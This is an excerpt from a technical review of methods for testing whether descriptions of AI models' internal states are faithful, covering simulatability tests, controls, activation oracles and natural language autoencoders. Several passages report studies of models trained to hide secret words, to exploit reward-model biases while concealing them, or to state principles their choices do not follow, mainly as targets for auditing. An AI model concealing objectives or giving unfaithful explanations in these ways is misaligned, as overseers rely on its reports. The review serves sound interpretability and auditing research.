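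OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation in a dilemma about a vehicle. Driving straight on would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The stated principle predicts the first answer, just as the lava in description D predicts the step to the left. Only the altered case shows that the choice did not follow the principle.

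An explanation can produce a positive gain without containing anything only the model could know. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from a different developer that had given the same answer. The average normalised gain was between 30 and 36 per cent with a model's own explanations, depending on the model family, and between 28 and 33 per cent with the replacements. Self-explanations had a consistent but small advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which seems reasonable. But by the same figures, roughly nine-tenths of the gain was available from a model with no access to the internals of the model being explained.

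Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern when language models answered questions about a passage of text. The reader had to predict a model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Seeing Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning for the first question improved the reader's predictions of Llama's second answer by 24 points and of two other models' answers by 18 points on average. Most of the benefit came from information about the passage that would help anyone answer questions on it, and a smaller part was specific to Llama.

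The study also compared different ways of presenting the same evidence. A separate method identified the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the model's answer. When a fixed template quoted that sentence, the reader's accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model. When a language model put the evidence into one fluent sentence, accuracy rose by only about 2 points, probably because the paraphrase lost details that the quotation had kept. Polishing a description can therefore make it less informative even as it becomes easier to read.

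### Human readers and altered questions

Language models are convenient readers, but explanations that help them may not help people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 people general-knowledge questions that a "robot" (in fact GPT-4) had answered with yes or no, and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. Language models generated three sets of altered questions. The researchers designed four more sets, which reversed an assumption, replaced a key term, changed a word such as "all" to "some", or added context.

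Explanations raised the participants' accuracy in predicting the model only slightly, from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, but made them much more confident, raising their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points on one set of model-written questions to a gain of 6 on questions with added context. Questions with a reversed assumption were the hardest. Participants correctly predicted only 36 per cent of those answers without an explanation, which is worse than a coin toss, and 40 per cent with one.

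The participants' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. Explanations helped little when the alteration concerned a condition they had not mentioned, and sometimes they made a correct prediction worse. In one case, a persuasive explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant reasonably inferred that the model would judge police officers' work to be dangerous, but the model had answered otherwise.

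Language models acting as readers gained far more than people did, by about 30 points on average for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On questions that people also answered, a model's prediction matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time. A large gain for a model reader is therefore poor evidence that a description will help a person.

Hong and Roth also measured how often model readers repeated the original answer. Explanations usually made this less common, especially when the original answer was wrong. In those cases, GPT-4's explanations reduced repetition by 20 to 30 points on questions written by language models, but by much less on most of the others. A test of an agent needs some altered situations that change its action and some that don't. Otherwise, a description can score well by leading the reader to expect a change every time, or never to expect one.

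### Readers that solve the task themselves

A capable reader may ignore the description. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in tests with text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as professions or emotions. Language models, acting as readers, saw examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then tried to predict its decisions on new texts.

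The test contained equal numbers of texts that the classifier had sorted correctly and incorrectly, so a reader who always chose the correct category would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, readers who knew only the task and the names of the categories scored above 70 per cent, which means they predicted at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. They presumably found the same texts difficult as the classifier did and made some of the same errors. Adding explanations raised scores slightly for three of the four readers and lowered them for the fourth.

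The content of the explanations often made surprisingly little difference to readers' scores. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the category "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave "Ph.D." and "Professor" as terms that counted against the category. Readers averaged 71 per cent with both. Explicitly telling readers to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Poché and colleagues say that these results are consistent with readers taking a shortcut but do not prove that they ignored the explanations.

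One possible fix is to hide the category names behind labels such as "Class_0", so that the reader has to learn what each label means. Poché and colleagues showed that this can fail by adding a baseline that "explained" each decision by naming the category, which taught the reader that Class_0 meant "surgeon". This baseline contains no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real explanation method in the comparison, because readers who knew what the labels meant could go back to sorting the texts themselves. Hiding the category names in the explanations too would not fully solve the problem, because synonyms can reveal them.

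The readers in these experiments were fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason step by step before answering. Stronger readers might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them, so it is hard to predict whether explanations would help them more or less.

Poché and colleagues recommend several precautions, each of which can be adapted to agents. The most important is to include more cases in which the studied model makes mistakes. Suppose the grid agent takes the best step in 95 of 100 states. A reader who solves the maze and ignores the descriptions will then score 95 per cent, so the descriptions can add at most 5 points. If the agent errs in half of the test states, the same reader scores 50 per cent. The moved door creates one such error, because the agent steps left when the best step is to the right.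 Investigators can find others by comparing the agent's actions with those of a planning program that sees the whole board.

Selecting only the states that the reader got wrong without a description would be a mistake. If there are only two possible actions, a reader who starts with the wrong one becomes right whenever it switches, so any text that makes it switch will appear to help. Selecting states by the agent's errors is fairer because those errors do not depend on the reader. Researchers should also report results for errors and ordinary steps separately, since a describer might help with one and mislead about the other.

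Description C is the equivalent of the category-naming baseline for an agent, and is generated automatically for every state from the action the agent took. If a describer's text doesn't help readers predict the agent in altered situations better than description C does, the test hasn't shown that the text conveys anything beyond the action. Investigators who hide the names of actions, so that the reader has to predict "action 2" instead of "left", need another baseline that reveals only what the labels mean, because in a maze that information would be enough for a reader to start solving the maze again.

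Poché and colleagues also advise using several readers and reporting each one's results, repeating the test often enough to separate real effects from noise, and choosing tasks that readers cannot solve from general knowledge. In their experiments, explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Familiar games are therefore a bad choice for testing descriptions of agents, since a language model may know how people play them. A game with invented rules would be better, or an agent trained with an unusual reward, such as a reward for visiting doors in order of size, because the reader would have no obvious strategy to attribute to the agent.

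### Training descriptions to help the reader

Developers can reward a model for descriptions that help a reader predict its behaviour. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020 by training explaining models together with a reader. They rewarded the explaining model when the reader could predict its answer from the question and explanation together, and penalised it when the reader could do so from the explanation alone. For one model, this reduced leakage on the common-sense questions from 86 to 75 per cent. But with the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant.

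Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the idea to the reasoning that large language models write before they answer. In one set of experiments, they added a hint to a question, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X. A reader saw the model's reasoning and predicted how it would answer without the hint. This was easier when the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence if the hint had changed the answer, and didn't claim any influence if it hadn't. If the reader predicted wrongly, the model rewrote its reasoning up to ten times until the reader predicted correctly, and that version became training data.

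After training, a score that combines detecting the hint's influence with avoiding false alarms rose by about 35 points. The reader's accuracy on general variations of the questions, written by a language model, rose by only about 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one. Training apparently improved the models' reports of a particular kind of influence much more than their descriptions of their reasoning in general.

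Training a describer in this way would create another problem. Because the reward depends only on the reader's success, the describer could improve its score by inferring from the visible scene what the agent usually does there. Its descriptions could then help the reader predict the agent without accurately reporting the latent. Its gain on the kinds of changes used in training would also no longer be independent evidence of faithfulness. A describer trained on episodes with moved doors would at least need to be tested on another kind of change, such as a low battery.

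## Does the content come from the latent at all? Controls and known answers

A description can help a reader predict an agent even if none of its content comes from the agent's latent. The describer may have inferred the description from the scene, as a person watching the agent would. To test this, researchers change or remove the describer's input and check whether its descriptions change too.

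The agent's input and the describer's own knowledge are two rival sources. The input can reach the describer openly, if researchers supply a picture of the board along with the latent, or indirectly, if the describer recovers the board from the latent and restates it. The wording of the question matters as well, because "Is it avoiding the lava?" suggests an answer and "Left or right?" forces one. Four controls expose these sources:

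| Control | What the describer receives | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| No latent | the question, with a blank or unrelated vector | default answers and answers that the wording suggests |
| Observation only | the question and everything the agent has observed | content that the input and general knowledge can supply |
| Another moment | the same question and scene, with a latent from a different step | content that does not depend on the latent |
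| Different agent | the latent of an agent that had the same observations but learned something else | content that any agent would produce in this situation |

For an agent with memory, an observation-only control that receives only the current image is too weak. The agent computes its latent from its whole history, so the control will perform worse than the latent simply because the latent includes the past. A fair control receives the whole history but still lacks φ, the function the agent learned for turning that history into a latent. Privileged information, which is found only in the internals, must therefore reflect what the agent has learned or how it processes its history.

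If the describer and the control score equally well, the description may still be faithful. The tie means only that the test can't tell.

### What a describer can score without the latent

In a study released in September 2025 and revised for a 2026 conference, Li and colleagues applied the observation-only control to two describers of language models. Patchscopes needs no training. It copies the vector for the last word of a text into a second run of the model, which then completes a phrase such as "The name of the city is". The researchers inserted the vector at every layer in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the outputs contained the right answer. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the describer on questions and answers about latents. The trained describer receives the vectors for all the words in the text and gives one answer.

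The task was to supply six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. In the control, the same language model read the original text and the question as ordinary words, with no latent. With Llama 3.1, LIT averaged 64 per cent correct, Patchscopes 38 per cent and the control 64 per cent. With Ministral, the figures were 61, 27 and 68 per cent. LIT beat the control on some kinds of fact, including athletes' sports (84 to 76 per cent with Llama), but lost on others. Patchscopes was also unstable. Running the same jobs in a different order raised its average with Llama from 38 to 49 per cent.

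LIT never received the text, so it must have used the latents to answer correctly. But it might have used only the text that the latents preserve. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its vectors. Given the vectors for all the words, the model reproduced texts it hadn't seen in training almost word for word, including the phrase "released in the United States on May 2, 2003". Given only the last vector, the best version kept the structure but changed the date to "September 23, 2003".

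The researchers then gave an ordinary copy of Llama the reconstructed texts and no latents. It averaged 64 per cent, the same as LIT. A describer could therefore reach LIT's score by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge. LIT may not work this way, but this task cannot rule it out. The same problem arises if a maze agent's latent preserves most of the visible board, because "there is a door on the left" may then only restate what the agent sees.

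### Facts that only the studied model had learned

A better test uses facts that are in neither the input nor the describer's general knowledge. Li and colleagues created such a test by training models on biographies of fictional people. Each person had six attributes, including a country and a favourite food, sport and drink. They then took latents from the model as it processed a text containing a person's name, and asked the describer about that person's attributes.

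They made three versions. In the first, the attributes fit stereotypes, so that Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles them, which puts Aziz in France with a liking for skiing. In the third, everything is invented: Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball. These are the results for Llama on the question about countries:

| Version | Text only, no latent | Patchscopes | LIT |
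|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's 72 per cent, scored when the facts matched the names, is weak evidence that it read the model's internal state. Given latents from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, the describers agreed more often with the original stereotypes than with what the model had learned. On the invented people, neither describer gave a correct answer for any of the six attributes.

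The describers may instead have scored zero because they had no words for "Veloria" or "zephyrball". Li and colleagues therefore trained the describer on a larger set of invented people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. LIT now averaged 24 per cent over the six attributes and Patchscopes 35 per cent. They then used the same describer to read a model that had never been trained on facts about these people. A faithful describer would have had nothing to report, but LIT averaged 27 per cent and Patchscopes 37 per cent. Guessing among ten answers accounts for some of this, but the describers did no better when the model had been trained on the facts, so their scores are no evidence that they read the facts from the model.

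Agents without language are harder to test because a different model must always describe their states. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's latents, LIT's average on the original six kinds of fact fell from 64 to about 8 per cent. The descriptions were still fluent, but for a text about a battalion that gave up a place in Vietnam, Ministral produced a sentence about a new species of butterfly from Australia. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might fix this.

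### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on a wider range of tasks to see whether they could go beyond the text. An activation oracle is a language model that answers arbitrary questions about another model's latents, which the literature calls activations. It starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols, and at each placeholder the researchers change the oracle's own vector h by adding the latent v, rescaled to the same length:

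h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle learned from about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about instructions the studied model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In still others, it had to predict the words before or after the passage that the latents came from, which it could not do by repeating that passage.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on latents from the original model, then tested them on copies of the model that had since learned something new. In one test, 20 copies had learned to play Taboo, in which they gave clues to a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. The researchers also rebuilt the shuffled version of the fictional biographies. On three openly available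 models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent for an untrained oracle to about 14 per cent after the full training. It was 35 per cent on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, where the amount of training made no clear difference.

These answers were neither in the prompt nor in the oracle's general knowledge, so the oracles did extract some privileged information, but they were wrong far more often than right. Karvonen and colleagues note that an oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low, because they did not train it to express doubt. Asking it how sure it is doesn't help much. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence, and direct self-report came last on all four oracles. In one example, the oracle reported 100 per cent confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer.

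An oracle might also add its own conclusions. Anthropic gives the example of a language model that has picked up several clues about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle with practice in guessing demographics might combine those clues, which are all in the latent, and report its own conclusion, "Irish", as the model's belief. In the grid world, a describer that finds a door and a low battery in the latent might similarly report a plan to recharge before going through the door, even though the agent has no such plan.

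The different-agent control gives clearer evidence that some content comes from the latent. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to describers trained by reconstruction. Three copies of a base model, each of which had learned a different Taboo word, processed the same text. The describer, which had been trained only on the base model, gave a different answer for each copy. If it had only been recovering the text, its answers would have been the same.

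### The wording of the question

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, showed how much an oracle's answer can depend on the question. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. It nearly always recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Jo took latents from the point where the model was writing "walk", so the answer was certain to be available, and asked an oracle about them. The oracle correctly answered "walk" for 2 of 16 latents when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", for 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?", and for 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

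The oracle answers a closed question even when the latent contains nothing relevant. When Jo put the walk-or-drive question to latents from unrelated texts, such as recipes and philosophy, the oracle said "drive" in 19 of 23 usable answers. "Drive" is therefore almost no evidence about this model. "Walk" is some evidence, because the oracle said it in 15 of 22 cases (68 per cent) just before the model wrote its recommendation, compared with 17 per cent for the unrelated texts. Nearby words also had some influence, since the oracle said "walk" in 12 of the 13 cases where only that option appeared in the surrounding text. Jo calls the results preliminary because they come from one model, one question and few cases.

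The order of the options can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", repeating the question with the options reversed, and averaging the results. Anyone who asks whether the grid agent expects the door on the left or the right should do the same. They should also ask about unrelated latents in exactly the same words, and about latents for which they already know the answer.

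### Absent from the latent, or not put into words

When a describer doesn't mention the battery, the latent may contain nothing about it, or the describer may have failed to put it into words. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, separated these cases. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), and then trained activation oracles on latents from those copies. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to become especially good at reading that model.

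Oracles were worse at naming a model's secret word when they had been trained on a copy with the same secret. For models that gave helpful clues and had trained only on Taboo, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word managed 71 per cent, and those trained on a copy with the same word managed 35 per cent. When one model held both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" copy gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the oracle trained on the "moon" copy did the reverse. All the oracles were less accurate on models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller there.

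Even when the oracle did not report the secret word, the information was still present in its internal vectors, and a probe could recover the word from them far more often than the 20 per cent expected by chance. Bersia and Gaintseva then removed the changes that training had made to some of the oracle's layers. Doing this in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the secret word most consistently, which suggests that training had altered how the oracle turned the information into an answer. They did not identify the exact mechanism, but an oracle may learn to ignore whatever is present in every training example because it doesn't help distinguish one answer from another.

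If so, a describer trained only on an agent that always looks for doors might learn not to mention that goal. Training on agents with different goals would be one precaution. When a description omits something, a successful probe on the latent shows that the information was there. A failed probe doesn't prove the information was absent, because the latent may encode it in a way that a simple classifier can't detect.

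Probes need controls too. Bersia and Gaintseva's probes on the Taboo models identified the secret word almost perfectly, even when the conversation was about something else. But the same trained copies of the model appeared in both the probes' training and test data, so the probes might have been identifying the copy rather than its secret word.

### Reading the latent before the explanation exists

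An investigator can compare the reason an agent states with a reason in its latent, instead of looking for a known fact. Mendi and Bent (2026) found in *Why2Speak* that the timing of the probe is crucial for this comparison. Their agent is a language model that follows a group conversation and repeatedly decides whether to speak or stay silent, writing out its reasoning before each decision. The conversations came from scenarios that each contained one of five reasons to speak, such as an error to correct or a term to define. Mendi and Bent call this the gold reason.

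Another language model sorted the agent's stated reasons into the same five types. The stated reason matched the gold reason in 37.8 per cent of cases for the original model, 42.5 per cent after training that rewarded correct decisions, and 47.4 per cent after training that also rewarded decisions that depended on the reasoning. These differences are hard to interpret because two human annotators who sorted 120 explanations agreed on the type only 38 per cent of the time. More fundamentally, the gold reason describes the conversation, so a policy might speak for another reason and report it faithfully, or name the gold reason without having used it.

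Mendi and Bent therefore trained probes to predict the type of reason from the model's latents, and looked at cases where the stated and gold reasons differed. For the original model, a probe applied after the reasoning matched the stated reason 40 per cent of the time and the gold reason 20 per cent. This doesn't establish that the model meant what it wrote, because the model had already processed its own explanation and the probe could have recovered the stated reason from that text. Applied before the reasoning began, the probe matched the stated reason 26 per cent of the time and the gold reason 35 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

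Mendi and Bent conclude that the models construct their stated reasons while reasoning, and that agreement between the probe and those reasons largely disappears in all three policies when the probe is applied before the reasoning. This fits poorly with their result for the policy rewarded only for correct decisions, where the probe matched the stated reason 51 per cent of the time both before and after reasoning. With fewer than 90 cases per policy, the data cannot settle the question. Either way, a probe can test an explanation only if the explanation has not yet entered the latent.

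A maze agent writes no text, and a separate describer's text never enters the agent's latent unless someone feeds it back. But a latent recorded after the agent moves can still contain the result of the move, so an investigator who wants to know why the agent stepped left should record the latent before the step. A robot that writes plans in words before acting has the same problem as Mendi and Bent's model.

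### Building known answers for agents without language

The tests with secret words and fictional people work because the researchers chose the answers. Researchers can also choose the answers for agents that have never processed language, in at least three ways.

Researchers can write the policy themselves. A short program for the grid world might store the door's last seen position and the battery level, go to the charger if the level is below 20, and otherwise head for the door. The program's variables are known exactly, but a describer takes a vector as input. Researchers can list the variables as numbers m and compute z = Wm, where W is a fixed random matrix. The describer learns this code from some combinations of values and is tested on others. Such a code is probably tidier than anything a trained network would develop. The alternative is to train a network to imitate the program.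 This gives a more realistic latent but a less certain answer, because the network may copy the behaviour without storing the same variables. Researchers should use probes and latent edits to confirm that the latent contains the door's position before treating it as the correct answer.

Investigators can also plant beliefs through training. Suppose there are four coloured doors, and the reward is always behind the blue one for one agent and the red one for another. Both agents start in the same place with the same view. Neither the scene nor general knowledge reveals which door an agent will favour, so a describer that guesses is right a quarter of the time. Each agent's behaviour shows whether it has learned its rule. A describer trained on these agents might learn to recognise each one and recall its colour, as the Taboo probes may have done, so the test should use agents that played no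 part in the describer's training.

Creating a belief within an episode avoids that problem, because the same agent holds different beliefs at different times. *Machine Theory of Mind* did this by swapping objects outside the agent's view. For the moved door, a test needs at least these cases:

| What happens to the door | Expected content of the latent | Answer from the board alone |
|---|---|---|
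| stays on the left | left | left |
| moves from left to right, out of view | left | right |
| moves from left to right, in view | right | right |
| moves from right to left, out of view | right | left |

The move in full view catches a describer that always reports where the door was first. The second hidden move, from right to left, catches one that gives "left" by default. States in which the door has moved out of view should also have their own score. If they make up 50 of 1,000 test states, a describer that uses only the board will be right 95 per cent of the time overall while getting all 50 wrong.

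### Testing "the door is on the right"

Description B, "the door is on the right", is the board-only answer in the second row of the table. An investigator can test where it came from by asking the describer, "Where does the agent expect the door?" and varying its inputs. Suppose the describer answers "right" when given both the latent and a picture of the board, when given only the picture, and when given the same picture with a latent from an episode in which the agent last saw the door straight ahead. B then comes from the board, and offering it as a report of the latent is confabulation. A describer that gives description A, "it expects the door on the left", should change its answer to "straight ahead" when the latent is swapped in this way and the picture stays the same.

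If the describer outputs "right" without a picture, the investigator needs to know how often it does so with an unrelated latent. A high rate would suggest a default answer, like "drive" in Jo's experiment. If the rate is low, the latent may contain the new position, perhaps because the door's movement changed something the agent could see. The supposedly known answer would then be wrong, and B might be faithful. The agent's step to the left would be evidence against this, but a latent can hold information that the policy doesn't use at that step.

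### Agents that nobody designed

Failure on a known-answer test is more informative than success. A describer that reports the actual board when the investigator has planted a different belief shouldn't be trusted on harder cases. One that passes has shown only that it can read certain content in agents built to contain it, and training on a narrow task may make that content unusually easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by using secret-word models whose training data was 90 per cent ordinary conversation, but they still describe their benchmarks as simplified and narrow.

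A naturally trained agent may not represent the world in the same terms as its investigators. It might have no variable for the door and represent only which squares tend to lead to reward. A describer that has passed every test about doors could still say "it expects the door on the left", because it learned to give that kind of answer. The test would not reveal the mistake, since nobody knows the correct answer for this agent and the investigator asked only about doors.

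The controls still work on such an agent, because swapping or removing a latent doesn't require knowing its content. Li and colleagues also suggest looking for inputs on which the describer and the studied model would give different answers. For a maze agent, these would be states in which the describer, shown only the agent's history, predicts the wrong step. If adding the latent reliably corrects the prediction, the describer has obtained information from the latent that it could not work out for itself. The investigator would still not know whether the rest of the description is true, or whether the content it names caused the step.

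## Can the latent be rebuilt from the text?

Nobody has a list of correct descriptions for a naturally trained agent's latents, but the latents themselves are always available, so researchers can check a description against them. One model turns the latent into text. A second model, which sees only the text, tries to rebuild the latent. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must have carried information about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues based their natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, on this procedure. The evidence so far comes from language models, and it shows that a text can pass the test even when most of its claims are false.

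### From vector to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and restore it from the compressed form, which here is English. The model under study stays frozen, while two copies of it learn new tasks, one as the describer and the other as the reconstructor. The describer writes four or five short passages about each latent. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the latent came from, reads these passages. A final learned step then converts its internal state at the last word into a vector.

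If d(z) is the description of latent z and R is the reconstructor, both models train to reduce the average squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one:

L = E[ ‖z − R(d(z))‖² ]

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where z̄ is the average latent:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖z − z̄‖² ]

The denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the text and always outputs the average. That reconstructor scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

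Suppose the grid agent's latent has only two numbers. The first is +2 when the agent expects the door on the left and −2 when it expects it on the right. The second is +1 when the battery is at 80 and −1 when it is at 40. If all four combinations are equally common, the average latent is (0, 0), and always guessing that average gives a squared error of 2² + 1² = 5. If a describer always names the expected side of the door but never mentions the battery, the reconstructor can recover the first number and guess 0 for the second. The error is then 1, and the FVE is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A describer that reports only the battery leaves an error of 4 and scores 0.2. FVE weights each fact by how far it moves the vector, which may have little to do with how much the fact matters for the agent's behaviour. A describer can score 0.8 without ever mentioning a low battery that will soon send the agent back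 to its charger.

### Learning to write the descriptions

The reconstructor outputs numbers, so it can learn by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement instead, because it outputs words, which can't be adjusted in small steps. It writes several texts for the same latent, and training makes the ones with the lowest reconstruction error more likely.

The loss doesn't require these texts to be readable, and in some early runs they became garbled while FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it for summaries listing the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The describer learned to produce these summaries from the corresponding latents, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This typically brought FVE to 0.3–0.4. The main training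 then raised it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models, while a penalty kept the describer's wording close to the style it had learned in the warm start.

Claude wrote its summaries without seeing the latents. It guessed from the input what a model reading that input might be processing. The describer therefore starts by imitating plausible accounts of the visible text, and it can learn to describe the latent itself only through later training on the reconstruction error.

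### Signs that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they could predict what a latent should contain. For all three models, descriptions scored better on all five tests as training went on, although some gains were small. On a classification test, the score of the describer for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that a language model that read only the original input would probably do well on all five tests. The results are therefore useful for comparing describers, but they cannot show that a describer found privileged information.

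Stronger evidence of that kind comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. The model answered once from the text, which is the observation-only control, and once from descriptions of its own latents at a few points in that text. It was more accurate from the descriptions with almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. The text did contain the information, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better by reading it directly. But Qwen's latents apparently held clues that Qwen could not report when asked.

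Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions help with auditing a target model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its developers had first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They had then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditing agent, also a language model, could question the target and inspect its internals. Its task was to discover that the target's odd habits came from exploiting known biases in reward models.

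In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when they had a natural language autoencoder. Auditors without one succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found a description that linked the behaviour to "known reward model biases". The descriptions did not help auditors find significantly more of the individual habits. When auditors could search only the pretraining corpus, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

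This is a real advantage over the alternatives, though most audits still failed. It is better evidence that the descriptions are useful than that they are faithful, because the describer began as a copy of the altered model, which had already learned about the invented study. If a latent contained only "chocolate in a recipe", the describer could have supplied the rest from its own weights. That would hardly matter to an auditor, since the knowledge originally came from the target model. Finding out what the latent contained at that moment would require repeating the test with a describer copied from the model before it learned about the study.

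### How many of the claims are true

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model is reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions of Opus 4.6's latents and compare them with the input. They sorted the claims by specificity into themes, entities and details. For a passage about Korean history, a description might claim that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty (a theme), that it mentions a historical figure called Jungjong (an entity), or that it contains a particular quotation (a detail). About 64 per cent of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28 per cent for entities and 24 per cent for details. Most false claims were at least related to the subject. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

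If false claims carry no information about the latent, deleting them should barely increase the reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on a related subject increased it more than deleting one on an unrelated subject. The pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject, and that true claims help most because they are usually closest. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still moves the rebuilt vector towards Korean history. The rate of false claims stayed flat, which supports their reading, because a loss that penalised falsehood itself should have reduced it.

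Repetition is a somewhat better guide. The researchers ran the describer on the last ten positions of each text, and claims from the final position were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier ones. They therefore read descriptions mainly for recurring themes. But a claim can also recur because of the describer's habits. If a describer outputs "door" for every latent from a maze, the claim will recur at every step whether or not the agent represents a door.

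More direct tests change a single claim and leave the rest of the text alone. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested 1,517 specific claims by a released describer for Qwen2.5-7B. A claim passed if replacing it with a false alternative clearly worsened the reconstruction, which showed that the reconstruction depended on it. Only about 2 per cent of the claims passed, although the descriptions as a whole rebuilt the latents well. The true share may be higher, because the test often misses content that the latent does contain. Rewording the descriptions barely affected the score, whereas masking their content words destroyed it. Dingeto concludes that the score depends mainly on the general subject of the text and that most of the specifics contribute little. Probes recovered specific facts from these latents about a third as accurately as they recovered the general subject,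 which suggests that the describer may often be writing details that the latent lacks.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found the same contrast by using the reconstructor to compare descriptions. For each of 40 conversations, he compared the description of one latent with eight descriptions of latents from other conversations. The right description produced the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. He then had another model write alternatives that differed from the original in one claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark". The original produced the closer reconstruction in only 60.2 per cent of these comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is compatible with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

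The near tie has a geometric explanation. Changing one word turned the rebuilt vector by an average of 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the true latent. The turn was almost at right angles to this error, so it hardly changed the error's size. A rival with one false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, whereas a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. A false claim in the original words therefore gave a closer reconstruction than a true one in new words. One weakness of Denamganaï's experiment is its assumption that the original description is true. When describers get most details wrong, some of the rivals may have replaced one false claim with another, and there is no reason to expect a judge to prefer either.

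Rewarding describers for true claims makes their descriptions more accurate, but it can also make them vague. Bazzani and Mossing first trained describers for 500 rounds on reconstruction, then for 50 more in which Claude Opus 4.8 also rewarded claims that matched the text and penalised claims that did not. The share of true claims rose substantially. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, the describer learned to make vague claims, which are less likely to be false because they rule out less. For a notice about a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary describer invented a Korean club at Loyola in Chicago, while the supervised one described an "academic event or presentation announcement" that was "likely" in a university setting.

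### Claims about the model's own processing

All of these accuracy checks compare a description with the input text. They do not test claims about what the model believes, plans or does with the information, which are the claims people most want from a description.

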